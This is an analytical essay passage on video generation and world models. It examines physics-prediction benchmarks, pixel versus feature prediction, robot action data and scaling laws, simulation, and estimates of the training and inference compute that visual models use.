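These abilities are useful for building one system that handles many visual tasks, and developers got them from models intended to make attractive clips. But video generation isn't yet the cheapest way to do any particular task. Hochlehnert and colleagues say that the models trail specialised ones, which are readily available for jobs such as depth estimation, and that generating video is expensive. They also leave open whether a model trained on video alone would learn from examples, or whether that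 ability depends on training on language.

### Tests of physical prediction

A model can draw a ball rolling down a slope but get its speed or direction wrong. Benchmarks used to rely largely on people or other models to judge whether a clip looked plausible. Newer ones compare the clip with real events or measure the motion in it. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) corrected a widely used set of 66 filmed experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets. The original researchers filmed each experiment from three angles and then repeated it.

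The model gets a starting frame and a description of the set-up, then generates five seconds of video. Software measures where movement happens, when it happens and how much there is, as well as the difference in pixels. It compares each measurement with the result for the second take of the same experiment, since even a real repeat never matches exactly:

score = ¼ × (S/S′ + T/T′ + W/W′ + E′/E)

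S, T and W measure how much the generated movement overlaps the real movement. S compares where movement happens, T compares where and when it happens, and W compares where it happens, weighted by the amount of movement. E is the average squared pixel error. The marked letters are the values for the second take, and each ratio is capped at 1. If the overlap with the real movement is 0.3 for a generated clip and 0.6 for the second take, the ratio is 0.5.

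Six video models scored roughly 25 to 35 out of 100. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reports scores from 29 to 45 for models that its researchers fine-tuned to better predict physical events. In that study, the larger of two Wan video models scored 38 and the smaller scored 29. This suggests that size may help, though the two models also differ in design.

A clip that shows the correct event half a second late loses points on timing, and a reasonable guess about which way a domino falls can be entirely wrong, so a score of 35 doesn't mean that a model gets 35% of physics right. The test also had faults. Of the 198 films that models had to match, 69 came with unclear instructions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. After the corrections, Wan 2.2 dropped from first place to third. Comparisons between models a few points apart are therefore unreliable, but all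 the models are far from matching a repeat of the experiment.

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) tested eight models on 40 tasks by extracting quantities such as positions and angles from generated clips and checking them against physical laws. Smooth, consistent video often failed these checks. *PVBench* (2026), which measures 46 aspects of a clip, also warns that convincing footage can still be physically implausible. The Rubik's Cube models likewise produced output that looked right but was incorrect.

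Physical accuracy matters more to some users of video models than to others. A film-maker may not care whether a splash follows the equations of fluid flow, but an engineer who wants to know whether a shelf will hold cares about little besides accuracy. For the engineer, a model that is convincing when wrong could do more harm than a crude one.

### Pixels, abstract features or 3D

LeCun blames some of this trouble on trying to predict every visible detail. Suppose a ball balanced on a wooden ridge is equally likely to roll left or right. A network trained to minimise squared pixel error gets the lowest error by drawing a faint ball on both sides. Modern generators avoid the blur by starting from random noise and producing one outcome or the other. But they are still trained to reproduce details such as the wood grain and the shadows.

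His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part of a clip into features, which are numbers that describe its contents. A second network predicts the features of the hidden part. Training compares this prediction with the features that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the real hidden part:

error = distance between P(E(visible part)) and E′(hidden part)

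E is the encoder, P the predictor and E′ the slow copy. The encoder can leave out details that are impossible to predict. But an encoder that gave every clip identical features would reduce the error to zero without learning anything, so designers have to prevent that. The error is also an unreliable measure of progress, because it can fall when the features become easier to predict.

In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) looked for physical knowledge in models trained in three ways. They froze each model and trained a small network, called a probe, to tell possible events from impossible ones using the model's internal features. One test used pairs of similar clips, and the probe had to classify both correctly. The other used scenes with two possible and two impossible clips, and the probe had to rate both possible clips above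 both impossible ones. Guessing would succeed on 25% of the pairs and 17% of the scenes.

| Family of models | What training asks for | Best score on pairs | Best score on scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Features of hidden parts | 95.0% | 66.0% |
| VideoMAE | Pixels of hidden parts | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| LTX-Video, a video generator | A clean clip from a noisy one | 83.0% | 48.4% |

The scores are for the most capable of the three kinds of probe that Punzo and colleagues tried. V-JEPA, which follows LeCun's approach, did better than the generator, but VideoMAE did about as well as V-JEPA, and it also predicts pixels. The scenes test used only 51 scenes, and V-JEPA's score varied a lot between runs, so its lower score than VideoMAE's on that test means little. The models were also trained on different data. A probe shows only that the information is present in a model's features, and a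 generator could have that information without using it to generate a clip.

Scores did not rise steadily with model size, which gives some reason to doubt that using much more compute would improve physical understanding. However, scores on the pairs were already so high that there was little room to improve.

Tong and colleagues similarly compared ways of encoding images in models that handle both text and pictures. The models generated better pictures and answered visual questions better with features from SigLIP 2, their usual encoder, than with patches compressed so that the image could be redrawn from them. With raw pixels, the pictures were worse than with SigLIP 2, but the answers were fairly close in quality. The result supports abstract features in general more than it supports JEPA, because captions had already helped shape which information SigLIP 2 keeps.

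An explicit 3D model is a third option, and the one closest to World Labs' product. It stores the positions of objects and computes the image from them. A point X metres to the side of the camera's line of sight and Z metres ahead appears f × X/Z pixels from the centre of the frame, where f is the focal length in pixels. Because the positions are stored, a program can draw the room from any viewpoint, and a chair that goes out of view is still in the same place when the camera turns back.

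The six-face cube experiment indirectly supports keeping a full record of the scene, since the model did far better when nothing was hidden. But coordinates alone don't determine what happens next, since even a perfect 3D scan of the cube contains no rule for how a turn moves the stickers. Water, smoke and cloth are also hard to store as a set of fixed shapes. Measured 3D data are scarce too, so a model built this way would probably still have to learn most of the structure from ordinary video.

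Pixel prediction can use the most compute, but if abstract features or stored geometry give the same ability with less compute, competition will push developers towards them.

### What text leaves out

The Rubik's Cube also shows how compact a description in symbols can be. Each video has 81 frames of 256 × 256 pixels, or about 16 million bytes before compression. The starting position, the camera and the lighting never change, so the videos differ only in their nine moves. There are 18 choices for the first move and 15 for each of the other eight, so a list of the moves takes log₂(18 × 15^8), or about 35 bits.

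For thousands of years, people have written down useful facts, such as which plants are poisonous and why bridges fall down, and left out details such as the exact pattern of leaves they saw. This supports Fridman's objection to LeCun that language is already highly compressed, since a model trained on raw video has to repeat work that people have already done. The Meta and Oxford results fit this view because training on text improved image generation even without a prompt. The researchers suggest that language may capture some of the structure of the world that images also capture.

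Tong and colleagues, who include LeCun, answer that text is "a lossy compression of reality" and omits much of its geometry, physics and causes. The cube is easy to represent in symbols because somebody designed it with a small number of exact states. No list of nine moves can describe how a towel falls over a chair, or how a person shifts their weight before standing up. Even a long description of either would leave the reader to imagine most of it.

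Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that many visual instructions are hard to put into words, such as exactly how to colour a map of surface angles. A single picture was enough to convey the task to their models. But a video model that fails to follow written instructions may only be bad at understanding text. The improvement on visual questions after visual pretraining is stronger evidence that text leaves something out, although plain text helped there too.

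It is unclear how much video a model would need to fill these gaps. It might need a great deal of footage to learn how cloth moves, or it might learn most of that early and spend the rest of its training on the details of the weave. The useful part may not come first, since the cube models drew the shape early and learned the hidden state late.

Like text, video doesn't record touch or force, so more YouTube footage would not supply them. A film of someone lifting a box shows how the box moves but not how hard the person pulls, and two boxes that look identical may weigh very different amounts.

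## Data for robots and other machines that act

A robot learning to lift a box needs recordings of the actions involved as well as the camera images. Each step of this embodied data includes the images before an action, the movement of the arm or hand, and the images after it. Engineers train two kinds of model on this data. A policy takes the current images and a goal and outputs an action. An action-conditioned world model predicts the images that would follow a proposed action, so a program can compare several actions before the robot tries one.

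People post ordinary video for their own reasons, but hardly anyone recorded their hand movements until a company paid them to. An hour of action data also takes somebody an hour to make. The data depend on the body that acted, since closing a simple gripper takes one number while a robot hand may have 22 joints to set. In *RoboJEPA*, a study from Meta, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) had to handle 26 ways of encoding an action across only 12 kinds of robot.

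### How many hours there are

Most robot data come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task. This is slow and ties up a robot. Zholus and colleagues combined 23 public datasets, some of them simulated, and got 6,692 hours of data with actions.

Companies have collected far more data without using robots. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes over 100,000 hours from people who did tasks with handheld grippers and cameras. The handheld gripper's path serves as the action, because a robot's gripper can follow the same path. The start-up Generalist had 270,000 hours in November 2025 and was adding 10,000 a week, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. By April 2026 it had over 500,000 hours, from wearable devices. In August Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on more than a million hours of first-person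 human video.

Ordinary first-person video contains no action data, but software can estimate it. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nvidia, estimated the camera's movement and the position of 21 points on the hand. The researchers expressed the wrist's motion relative to its starting position, which removes the effect of the wearer turning their head. They also converted the finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand. The estimates are noisy, but they provided action data for 20,854 hours of video.

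Cars are the other large source. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The table converts each collection to tokens at 256 tokens a frame and one frame a second, the rate used earlier for web video.

| Collection | Hours | Tokens | Time YouTube takes to gain as many hours |
|---|---|---|---|
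| Dyna Robotics, first-person video | 1,000,000 | 920 billion | 33 hours |
| Generalist, wearable devices | 500,000 | 460 billion | 17 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues, driving | 447,000 | 410 billion | 15 hours |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, handheld grippers | 100,000 | 92 billion | 3 hours |
| Zheng and colleagues at Nvidia, first-person video | 20,854 | 19 billion | 42 minutes |
| Zholus and colleagues, public robot data | 6,692 | 6 billion | 13 minutes |

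YouTube holds about 2,500 times as many hours as the largest of these. One frame a second is too slow for controlling a hand, but a higher frame rate would not change the comparison in hours.

### How models improve with more action data

Waymo's study is the most thorough on how to split a budget. The models saw five seconds of traffic and predicted the next eleven for eight road users at once. They received positions, speeds, road lines and traffic lights, not camera images. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, at seven compute budgets, and found

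N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44

where D counts training examples. Ten times the compute therefore calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many examples. At any given budget, the best model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it needed much more data for its size. The researchers suspect that this is because most driving is uneventful and a model has to see a great deal of it to meet the rare cases.

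The loss fell as a power law, but the curve flattened towards a constant at the largest budgets. Baniodeh and colleagues think this constant more likely comes from the limited dataset, the simple inputs and overlap between examples (each 30-second recording supplied about nine examples) than from real unpredictability in traffic. By the 6ND rule, one pass of their largest model through all 541 million examples would take roughly 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, a three-millionth of Grok 4's training compute. Training on half a million hours of driving can therefore take very little compute once software has reduced each scene to a list of positions.

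A model with low prediction error can still drive badly. If it drifts slightly to the left, it soon ends up in situations that no human driver got into, and its errors can build up. So the Waymo group also let the models drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time, and counted a failure when the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human had. Failures fell steadily as pretraining compute rose, though the group says its budgets covered too narrow a range to establish a law.

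Experiments on robot hands and arms have mostly varied the data rather than the compute. Zheng and colleagues at Nvidia trained on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video and found that the error in predicting hand movements fell by about the same amount with each doubling. Real robots also did better with each increase in data. *HumanScale* (2026) reports a similar trend from 100 to 5,000 hours. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), success on four real tasks rose with each addition of human data up to 7,831 hours, with the robot data and the number of training steps held fixed.

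The gains per hour of pretraining data shrink quickly. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), a policy succeeded in 69.5% of simulated trials with no first-person pretraining, 71.2% with 100 hours and 80.0% with 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 hours, each tenfold increase added about 4.4 points on average. Xiaomi's robots, tested in unfamiliar rooms, succeeded 26% of the time with no action pretraining, 53% with about 2,500 hours and 75% with 20,000, with the last doubling adding six points.

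Dyna's test covers the widest range. According to topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the average score on 14 tasks after some training on robot data was 20% with 1,000 hours of human video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. One task, turning a key in a lockbox, stayed at 0% through 100,000 hours and reached 90% with a million. If it was one of the 14 and the tasks were weighted equally, it accounted for more than six of the last eight points gained, and the other tasks barely improved on average with ten times the data. Dyna's announcement describes smooth progress without plateaus, which fits the average better than the individual tasks.

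The most impressive results come from Generalist, but they are harder to interpret. After about an hour of robot data per task, GEN-1 averaged 99% on jobs such as folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for models with no pretraining. GEN-1 had about twice as much data as GEN-0, but it also had more compute, reinforcement learning and other improvements. The company chose which tasks to show, and it says that some others it tried did not reach such rates. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li Yuan, August 2026) reports that GEN-1.5 could attempt a new task after seeing one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its parameters.

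### Where scaling stalled

Generalist also found that a version of GEN-0 with one billion parameters was too small for its data. It stopped improving early in training, while versions with six and seven billion parameters kept improving. Xiaomi's team, by contrast, called data volume "the primary bottleneck" in its experiments. Models trained on 2,500 or 5,000 hours began to overfit, and enlarging the model reduced prediction error less than adding data did.

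RoboJEPA gives the clearest picture of a dataset running out. Zholus and colleagues trained world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters, using up to 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP. They fitted the prediction error with

L = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

in which the exponent itself changes as compute grows, so the returns need not follow a single power of C. A fit to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models closely. With the published constants for real-robot data, only about 2% of the error at the largest budget was still avoidable. The team had gone through the same recordings several times, and it concluded that further progress would probably need more varied robot data and not just more parameters.

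Some of the apparent limit came from the training method. On a task where the arm had to reach around an obstacle, a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. During training, the models had predicted only two steps ahead from their own output. When the researchers increased this to ten steps and used sharper images, larger models did better and the error floor dropped. Models still needed about 10^20 FLOP of training to move the arm to a target, and about 10^22 to push an object towards one.

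### Learning mostly from ordinary video

If most of what a robot needs is general knowledge of how scenes change, ordinary video could teach that part and a little action data could teach the rest. Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the best-known attempt at this. According to Zholus and colleagues, Meta's researchers first trained an encoder on over a million hours of internet video by having it predict the features of hidden parts. They then trained a second network on a small amount of robot data to predict how the features change when a robot's arm moves.

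The resulting system controls a robot arm by searching for suitable actions. A person supplies a photograph of the finished task, and the encoder turns it into features. The program tries many random sequences of actions in the model, keeps those whose predicted result is closest to the photograph's features, and samples new sequences around them. The robot performs the first action of the best sequence, and then the program plans again. V-JEPA 2 could handle objects with a real arm without training on the particular task. RoboJEPA uses the same method with much more robot data. Its largest model succeeded in 67% of grasps but only 27% of attempts to pick something up and put it elsewhere.

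Tong and colleagues tested how little action data a model might need. Their models took four frames from a wheeled robot's camera and a movement written as text, and predicted the next view. To reach a goal, a program compared 120 candidate routes of two seconds each. The team trained every model on 200 billion tokens and varied the share from robot navigation between 0.1% and 25%. Performance levelled off at 1%. In another test, training on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of plain video gave better routes than training on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone.

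One per cent of 200 billion tokens is still 2 billion, or about 8 million frames. Some clips in the other 99% had captions describing physical actions, so that portion also contained some action information. Navigation is an easy case, because three numbers describe each movement and the robot touches only the ground. A robot hand that has to detect by touch whether a lid is cross-threaded may need a much larger share of action data.

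Other results suggest the same thing, though. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes a video generator with 14 billion parameters that controls a robot in real time and adapts to a new robot with 30 minutes of data. *DreamDojo* (2026) describes a world model that learned from 44,000 hours of first-person video with few action labels, using codes that stand for the actions in place of the missing labels. Waymo's group found that when it left the car's own movements out of training, ten miles of other road users' driving were as useful as two or three miles of demonstrations. Waymo's own sensors recorded all of that driving, so dashcam footage from the web might be less useful.

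If 1% were enough at any scale, Dyna's million hours could accompany 100 million hours of ordinary video. With the middle exponent from the earlier video experiments, that would support a training run about 16 times as large as Grok 4's. Nearly all the compute would go into ordinary video, which would be worthwhile only if the robots kept improving as the amount of video grew.

### Simulation

A physics simulator stores the shape, mass and position of every object, calculates the forces, moves everything forward by a tiny time step and repeats. It uses compute to generate training data directly, recording each action and its result exactly without damaging real objects. Thousands of copies can run at once.

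Simulation has worked well for walking, where a robot's builder knows its weight and joints precisely and the ground is usually firm. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one policy on about 1,000 computer-generated bodies with two, four or six legs. The policy then controlled real robots without further training.

Handling objects is harder because so much depends on contact. To hold a jar of mass *m* between two fingers, a robot must press with a force of at least

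F = mg / 2μ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures the friction between finger and jar. For a one-kilogram jar, F is 9.8 newtons if μ is 0.5 and 16.3 newtons if it is 0.3. A policy that learned in a simulator with the higher friction to press with 12 newtons would drop the real jar every time. Simulators also approximate the instant of contact, often by letting objects overlap slightly, and a policy that learns by trial and error may come to rely on such faults. Cloth, liquids and crumbs are worse still.

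Engineers usually deal with a simulator's errors by varying friction, mass and lighting at random, so that the policy has to cope with a range of conditions. This works for errors they have thought of, but does little for a zip that jams in a way the simulator can't represent.

Another approach is to train robots in digital copies of real places. Someone films a kitchen, software reconstructs it in 3D, a policy is trained in the copy, and the robot then works in the real kitchen. Li, Li and Casado (2026) discuss this in *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics*, after World Labs' July purchase of SceniX, which the roboticist Yunzhu Li co-founded. The copy has the right layout and appearance, which removes one difference between training and the real kitchen. But somebody still has to measure or guess what each pan weighs and how stiff each drawer is.

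### Robots that collect their own data

Robots at work could supply data as a by-product. If 10,000 robots each worked eight hours a day, they would record 29 million hours in a year. That is more than all the collections in the table combined, and slightly more than the 25 million hours of video that a training run of Grok 4's size would need with the middle exponent.

A fleet that size has to be useful before anyone will buy it, so this source cannot do much for the first generation of robots. The recordings may also be repetitive. GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, and the last thousand repetitions probably added little to the first hundred. A policy also cannot simply imitate its own past behaviour, because it would copy its mistakes. Waymo's researchers excluded all miles that the cars drove themselves, to keep the quality of the data high. The recordings need a judgement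 of what went well, which reinforcement learning can use. Generalist says its models learned from experience to work faster than the people who had demonstrated the tasks.

World models can make better use of failures, since a dropped cup is as informative about the effects of a grip as a successful lift. 1X, which makes humanoid robots, reports that its world model improved with more data from robots acting on their own. It uses the model to compare policies without running each one on a robot, and says the results correlate highly with real tests.

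### Whether scale will be enough

Fei-Fei Li argues that language models have always had an advantage that robotics lacks, because their training data exactly match their goal. A language model trains on words and produces words, but a robot has to produce movements in three dimensions, and most web video contains no record of these. More such video may not fix the mismatch, so she favours simulation and 3D models.

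Generalist and Dyna reply, in effect, that the match can be made. Wearable devices record a person's movements as they happen, and estimated hand positions do nearly the same for first-person video. Differences between bodies also seem to matter less than people feared. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), a model from Physical Intelligence folded clothes with two industrial arms, though it had seen folding only on much smaller ones. The steady gains from human data across experiments are strong evidence for this side, and show that Li's objection applies much more to ordinary web video than to data that people collect for robots. However, collecting this better-matched data is slow, and most of the recordings still lack force and touch.

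Generalist's GEN-0 announcement has a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", but the company was clearly not collecting data faster than it could train on them. The announcement says its systems could process 6.85 years of recordings per day of training. At that speed, a pass through all 270,000 hours takes four and a half days, and a week's new recordings take four hours. Training a much larger model on the same recordings would take longer.

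Xiaomi's team had over 100,000 hours of data but lacked the compute to use more than 20,000 in its scaling experiments, because each experiment meant training several models. Compute limits laboratories with modest clusters, and Meta's results on pushing objects suggest that some skills won't appear without a lot of it.

Data are the limit for the companies with the most chips. Under the scaling laws for video, a single pass through a million hours of recordings would support a training run of between 2 × 10^23 and 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on the exponent. All of Colossus 2 could finish that run in less than an hour. The computing would cost at most about $1.6 million at Grok 4's cost per operation, while paying people even $10 an hour to make the recordings would cost $10 million. A run of Grok 4's size would need 25 million hours, which would take 48 years to collect at 10,000 hours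 a week.

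## How much compute visual and world models use today

There is too little robot data to keep a large training cluster busy, but there is enough ordinary video, and several companies have trained large models on it. The largest of these runs used an estimated 1/200 to 1/30 of Grok 4's training compute, based on published figures. The range is wide because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used to train a video model.

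Ethan He, an engineer who worked on Nvidia's Cosmos world model and then on xAI's video generator, Grok Imagine, gave useful inputs in Latent Space's *Why Video Agent models are next*. One open video model, LTX, has 19 billion parameters, and newer mixtures of experts might use about 20 billion per token. Cosmos trained on "tens of trillions" of visual tokens. If that means 20 to 50 trillion, the 6ND rule gives

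6 × (20 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

at the low end and 6 × 10^24 at the high end. The sum combines one model's size with another's data, so it describes a typical large video run and not any particular one. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 fall inside the same range, which fits Ethan He's remark that training a video model costs about as much as training a medium-sized language model. Guo and colleagues convert one PF-day to about 48.5 H100-hours, assuming 50% utilisation. At that rate the high figure comes to 3.4 million H100-hours, which 200,000 chips could supply in 17 hours.

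### From frames to FLOP

For a specific model, the token count has to come from the footage. Zhou, Rota Bulo and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive View Model*, describe a system from Meta and the University of Oxford that generates a scene along a requested camera path. An encoder first compresses each block of 8 × 8 pixels over four frames into one set of numbers. Video transformers usually then group these blocks in twos, both across and down, so that a token covers 16 × 16 pixels over four frames. Five seconds of 1280 × 720 video at 16 frames a second would come to

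(1280/16) × (720/16) × (80/4) = 72,000 tokens

A billion such clips would contain 72 trillion tokens, similar to the figure for Cosmos. A 1,000 × 1,000 pixel image has only about 3,900 tokens. Ethan He said developers train on images first because a model needs much less compute to learn what words refer to from a billion captioned images than from a billion captioned videos. Training a 20-billion-parameter model once on a billion images would take about 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

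The constant 6 is itself approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training AI models, gives a usual range of 5 to 8 for language models. For diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, it adds up the computation over all the steps. That method suits generation better than training, because training normally uses one noise level for each example. A single forward and backward pass is then enough, and the 6 still applies.

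Attention is the larger problem for video. It increases the 6ND figure by a fraction T/(8W), where W is the model's width and T is the number of tokens in view, which is large for video. The table uses the 16-pixel tokens above and a width of 5,000, which is reasonable for a model with 14 billion parameters. It also assumes that every token is compared with every other.

| Length of 720p video in view | Tokens | Attention, as a multiple of the rest |
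|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 72,000 | 1.8 |
| 10 seconds | 144,000 | 3.6 |
| 1 minute | 864,000 | 22 |
| 1 hour | 52 million | 1,300 |

Attention uses more compute than the rest of the model once a clip exceeds 40,000 tokens, which is less than three seconds of video. For five-second clips, 6ND leaves out nearly two-thirds of the compute, and correcting for this raises the range from Ethan He's figures to between 7 × 10^24 and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That correction is probably too big, since developers do much of their training on smaller frames. Zhou and colleagues, for example, started at 448 × 448 pixels.

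A developer could use almost any amount of compute by making clips longer, without collecting more footage, but most of that compute is avoidable. *Memorize When Needed* (2026) points out that adding remembered frames to a model's input makes the compute for attention grow with the square of the input length. It instead stores the memory in a small separate network, with negligible overhead. Zhou and colleagues' model retrieves only the earlier views relevant to the next clip, so the number of tokens in context stays bounded however long the video gets.

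### Atlas

Atlas, World Labs' own flagship model, is the obvious place to look for support for Johnson's claim. It takes text, images, depth maps and camera positions, and generates new views of a scene one frame at a time. It has 14 billion parameters and trains on sequences of up to 128 views at 1280 × 720, according to World Labs' technical account, *Atlas* (8 December 2026).

If each token covers 16 × 16 pixels of a single view, a view has 3,600 tokens and a full sequence has 460,800. The 6ND rule gives 3.9 × 10^16 FLOP per sequence. Each view attends only to itself and earlier views, which halves the usual cost of attention, but attention still adds 5.8 times the rest. World Labs also trains with a method called teacher forcing, in which the model sees a noisy copy of each view alongside clean copies of the earlier ones. This matches how the model works in use, where it builds on finished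 frames, and it roughly doubles the compute. Altogether:

3.9 × 10^16 × 6.8 × 2 ≈ 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP

So one full-length training sequence would take about as much compute as all of AlexNet's training. This depends heavily on patch size. With 32-pixel patches, a sequence has a quarter as many tokens and takes about an eleventh of the compute.

A run that used as much compute as Grok 4's would need about 950 million full-length sequences at the finer setting, or 120 billion views. The cost makes a run of that size unlikely. If World Labs had spent a tenth of its $1 billion funding round on one run at Grok 4's cost per operation, it would have bought about 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total.

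World Labs' September launch post, *Atlas* (2026), reports that the company trained a series of models of increasing size and found that "each new level of compute unlocked new model capabilities". The company expects the trend to continue. But the post's section on scaling has no curve, no compute totals and no list of which capabilities appeared at which level, so readers cannot tell how much ten times the compute helped, or whether better data and methods contributed to the gains. Academic researchers have begun to publish such measurements for the same task. *Scaling View Synthesis Transformers* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) systematically studies how models that generate new views improve with compute.

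World Labs reports that human raters preferred the finished Atlas model to each of five recent video generators at following a camera path, by margins from 75% to 94%. But Atlas received exact camera positions while the other models received a written description of the path, so the test mostly measures the benefit of having exact positions. World Labs also reports that Atlas had an average error of 2.5% on 3D reconstruction across seven benchmarks, compared with 2.9% for the best of five specialised models.

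World Labs pretrained Atlas on images and video, then trained it further on smaller sets of depth data. Pretraining on images and pretraining on video both improved its explicit 3D predictions. So ordinary footage taught the model something about space that the scarce depth data alone did not, as Fei-Fei Li would expect, though this does not show how much footage was needed. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an existing 14-billion-parameter video generator on about 8 million scenes and clips. On one set of filmed scenes, the resulting model scored 96.5 out of 100 for camera control, compared with 97.1 for the best specialised model and about 62 for the best of three rival world models.

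The table compares these runs with those of language models. The language model figures come from Epoch AI, and Meta's researchers published the compute for RoboJEPA, their robot world model. One figure is calculated from chip-hours. An open-source world model that generates one-minute clips was trained on 64 H100s for 15 days, which gives 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

| Model or run | Kind | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
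|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Language | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | Language | 6 × 10^25 | 1/8 |
| Large video generator, from Ethan He's figures | Video | 2.4 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^25 | 1/200 to 1/30 |
| Qwen3-235B | Language | 4.8 × 10^24 | 1/100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Language | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1/150 |
| 20-billion-parameter model, one pass over a billion images | Image | 5 × 10^23 | 1/1,000 |
| Atlas, for every million full-length sequences | World model | 5 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^23 | 1/10,000 to 1/1,000 |
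| Zhou and colleagues, one pass of fine-tuning | World model | 1.4 × 10^23 | 1/4,000 |
| RoboJEPA | Robot world model | 9.5 × 10^22 | 1/5,000 |
| Open one-minute world model, 2.6 billion parameters | World model | 3.3 × 10^22 | 1/15,000 |

The row for Zhou and colleagues excludes the pretraining of the generator they started from. The visual estimates are all imprecise, but each would still be below Grok 4 if it were ten times higher. Video models have already been trained with as much compute as some strong open-weight language models, but with far less than the largest runs used.

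### Generating video takes more compute than training

Generating videos with a model can take far more compute in total than training it. Sacra's *Why Sora failed*, an analysis of OpenAI's video app, estimates that a ten-second clip took about 40 minutes of chip time and cost $1.30. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs 9.5 × 10^17 FLOP in 40 minutes. That is almost twice AlexNet's training compute, and about as much as a language model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would need to write 500 long answers.

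Sacra also puts OpenAI's spending on video generation at $15 million a day. At $1.30 a clip, that would be 11.5 million clips a day and would keep about 320,000 chips running around the clock, nearly a fifth of OpenAI's fleet if they were H100s. This looks too high for an ordinary day, because Sacra gives the app about 5 million monthly users, who would each have to make more than two clips every day. But even with a tenth as many clips, generating them would take about two weeks to use more compute than training the largest video model in the table.

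Interactive worlds could need even more compute. World Labs argued in *RTFM* (2025), its announcement of an earlier real-time model, that world models will need much more compute than today's language models. Generating a 4K stream at 60 frames a second with ordinary video designs would take over 100,000 tokens a second, and remembering an hour of it would require attending to well over 100 million tokens. One pass of a 14-billion-parameter model at that speed would take seven H100s, excluding attention. Attention over 100 million tokens would raise the number needed for one viewer to around 18,000.

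World Labs called this infeasible and built RTFM to run on a single H100. RTFM stores each frame with its position in space and looks up only nearby frames when it draws a new one. Its stream was also less demanding than 4K. Distillation also saves compute, by training a model to do in a few steps what a slower version does in many. Zhou and colleagues' slower model takes 50 steps, with two predictions at each step to strengthen the effect of the instructions. The faster one takes four steps and one more pass to store the result, about a twentieth of the work. According to Ethan He, some Cosmos models ran in four or eight steps, and one for a simpler task needed only a single step.

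These savings lower the price, and people may respond by generating more. If a million people each spent an hour a day in a generated world that needed one H100 per person, they would use as many chip-hours in eight months as Grok 4's training did. This would add a large demand for compute without requiring a larger dataset or training run. Johnson's claim was about what goes into a single model, so heavy use would not support it.

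### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, six months after launching the app. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* says the app and website would close on 26 April, and the service that let other companies build on the model on 24 September. OpenAI also dropped plans to support video generation in ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told staff the company was pausing "side quests" to focus on coding and other high-productivity uses.

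Compute was part of the reason OpenAI decided to discontinue Sora. The app used a lot of it when all the leading AI companies were short of processing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Demand was also falling. Sacra reports that monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to about 1 million in February. OpenAI reportedly also gave up a $1 billion investment from Disney, which had licensed its characters for the app.

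The shortage matters more to Johnson's argument than the closure does. He described compute that needed a use, but a few months later the company that had done most to popularise generated video moved chips away from video because other work paid better.

OpenAI told Information Age that Sora's researchers would continue to work on simulating the world, with robotics as the aim (*OpenAI shutting down Sora video generator*). Other developers expanded, including xAI, which built Grok Imagine from scratch in three months in 2025. World Labs' September comparison covered five rivals, including Seedance 2.5 and Google's Gemini Omni Flash, and the company opened Atlas to customers in November.

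### Low returns or an immature method

One explanation for the gap between visual and language runs is that visual training returns less per FLOP. Ethan He, who has since left xAI to work on language models, holds a version of this view. He thinks video models get most of their intelligence from the language models that write their training captions and rewrite users' requests, and that the next advance will come from language-model agents that plan and edit videos. The experiments in which training on video barely improved language ability also suggest lower returns, at least for a company whose main product is an assistant.

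The other explanation is that nobody has found the right method yet. In the TWIML AI Podcast episode *World Models and the Future of Spatial AI with Justin Johnson* (2026), Johnson discussed why there is still no established recipe for building world models. Prestel, Baumann and colleagues (2026) say in *RayDer* that learning to generate new views from raw video remains hard to scale even though video is abundant. Training is brittle on realistic footage, where things move, and systems made of several networks improve unpredictably as they grow. Kim and colleagues found that a type of design rejected in earlier work can make the best use of compute, and traced the earlier failures partly to poor architecture choices. Few companies would spend $490 million on one training run while such basic design choices are unsettled.

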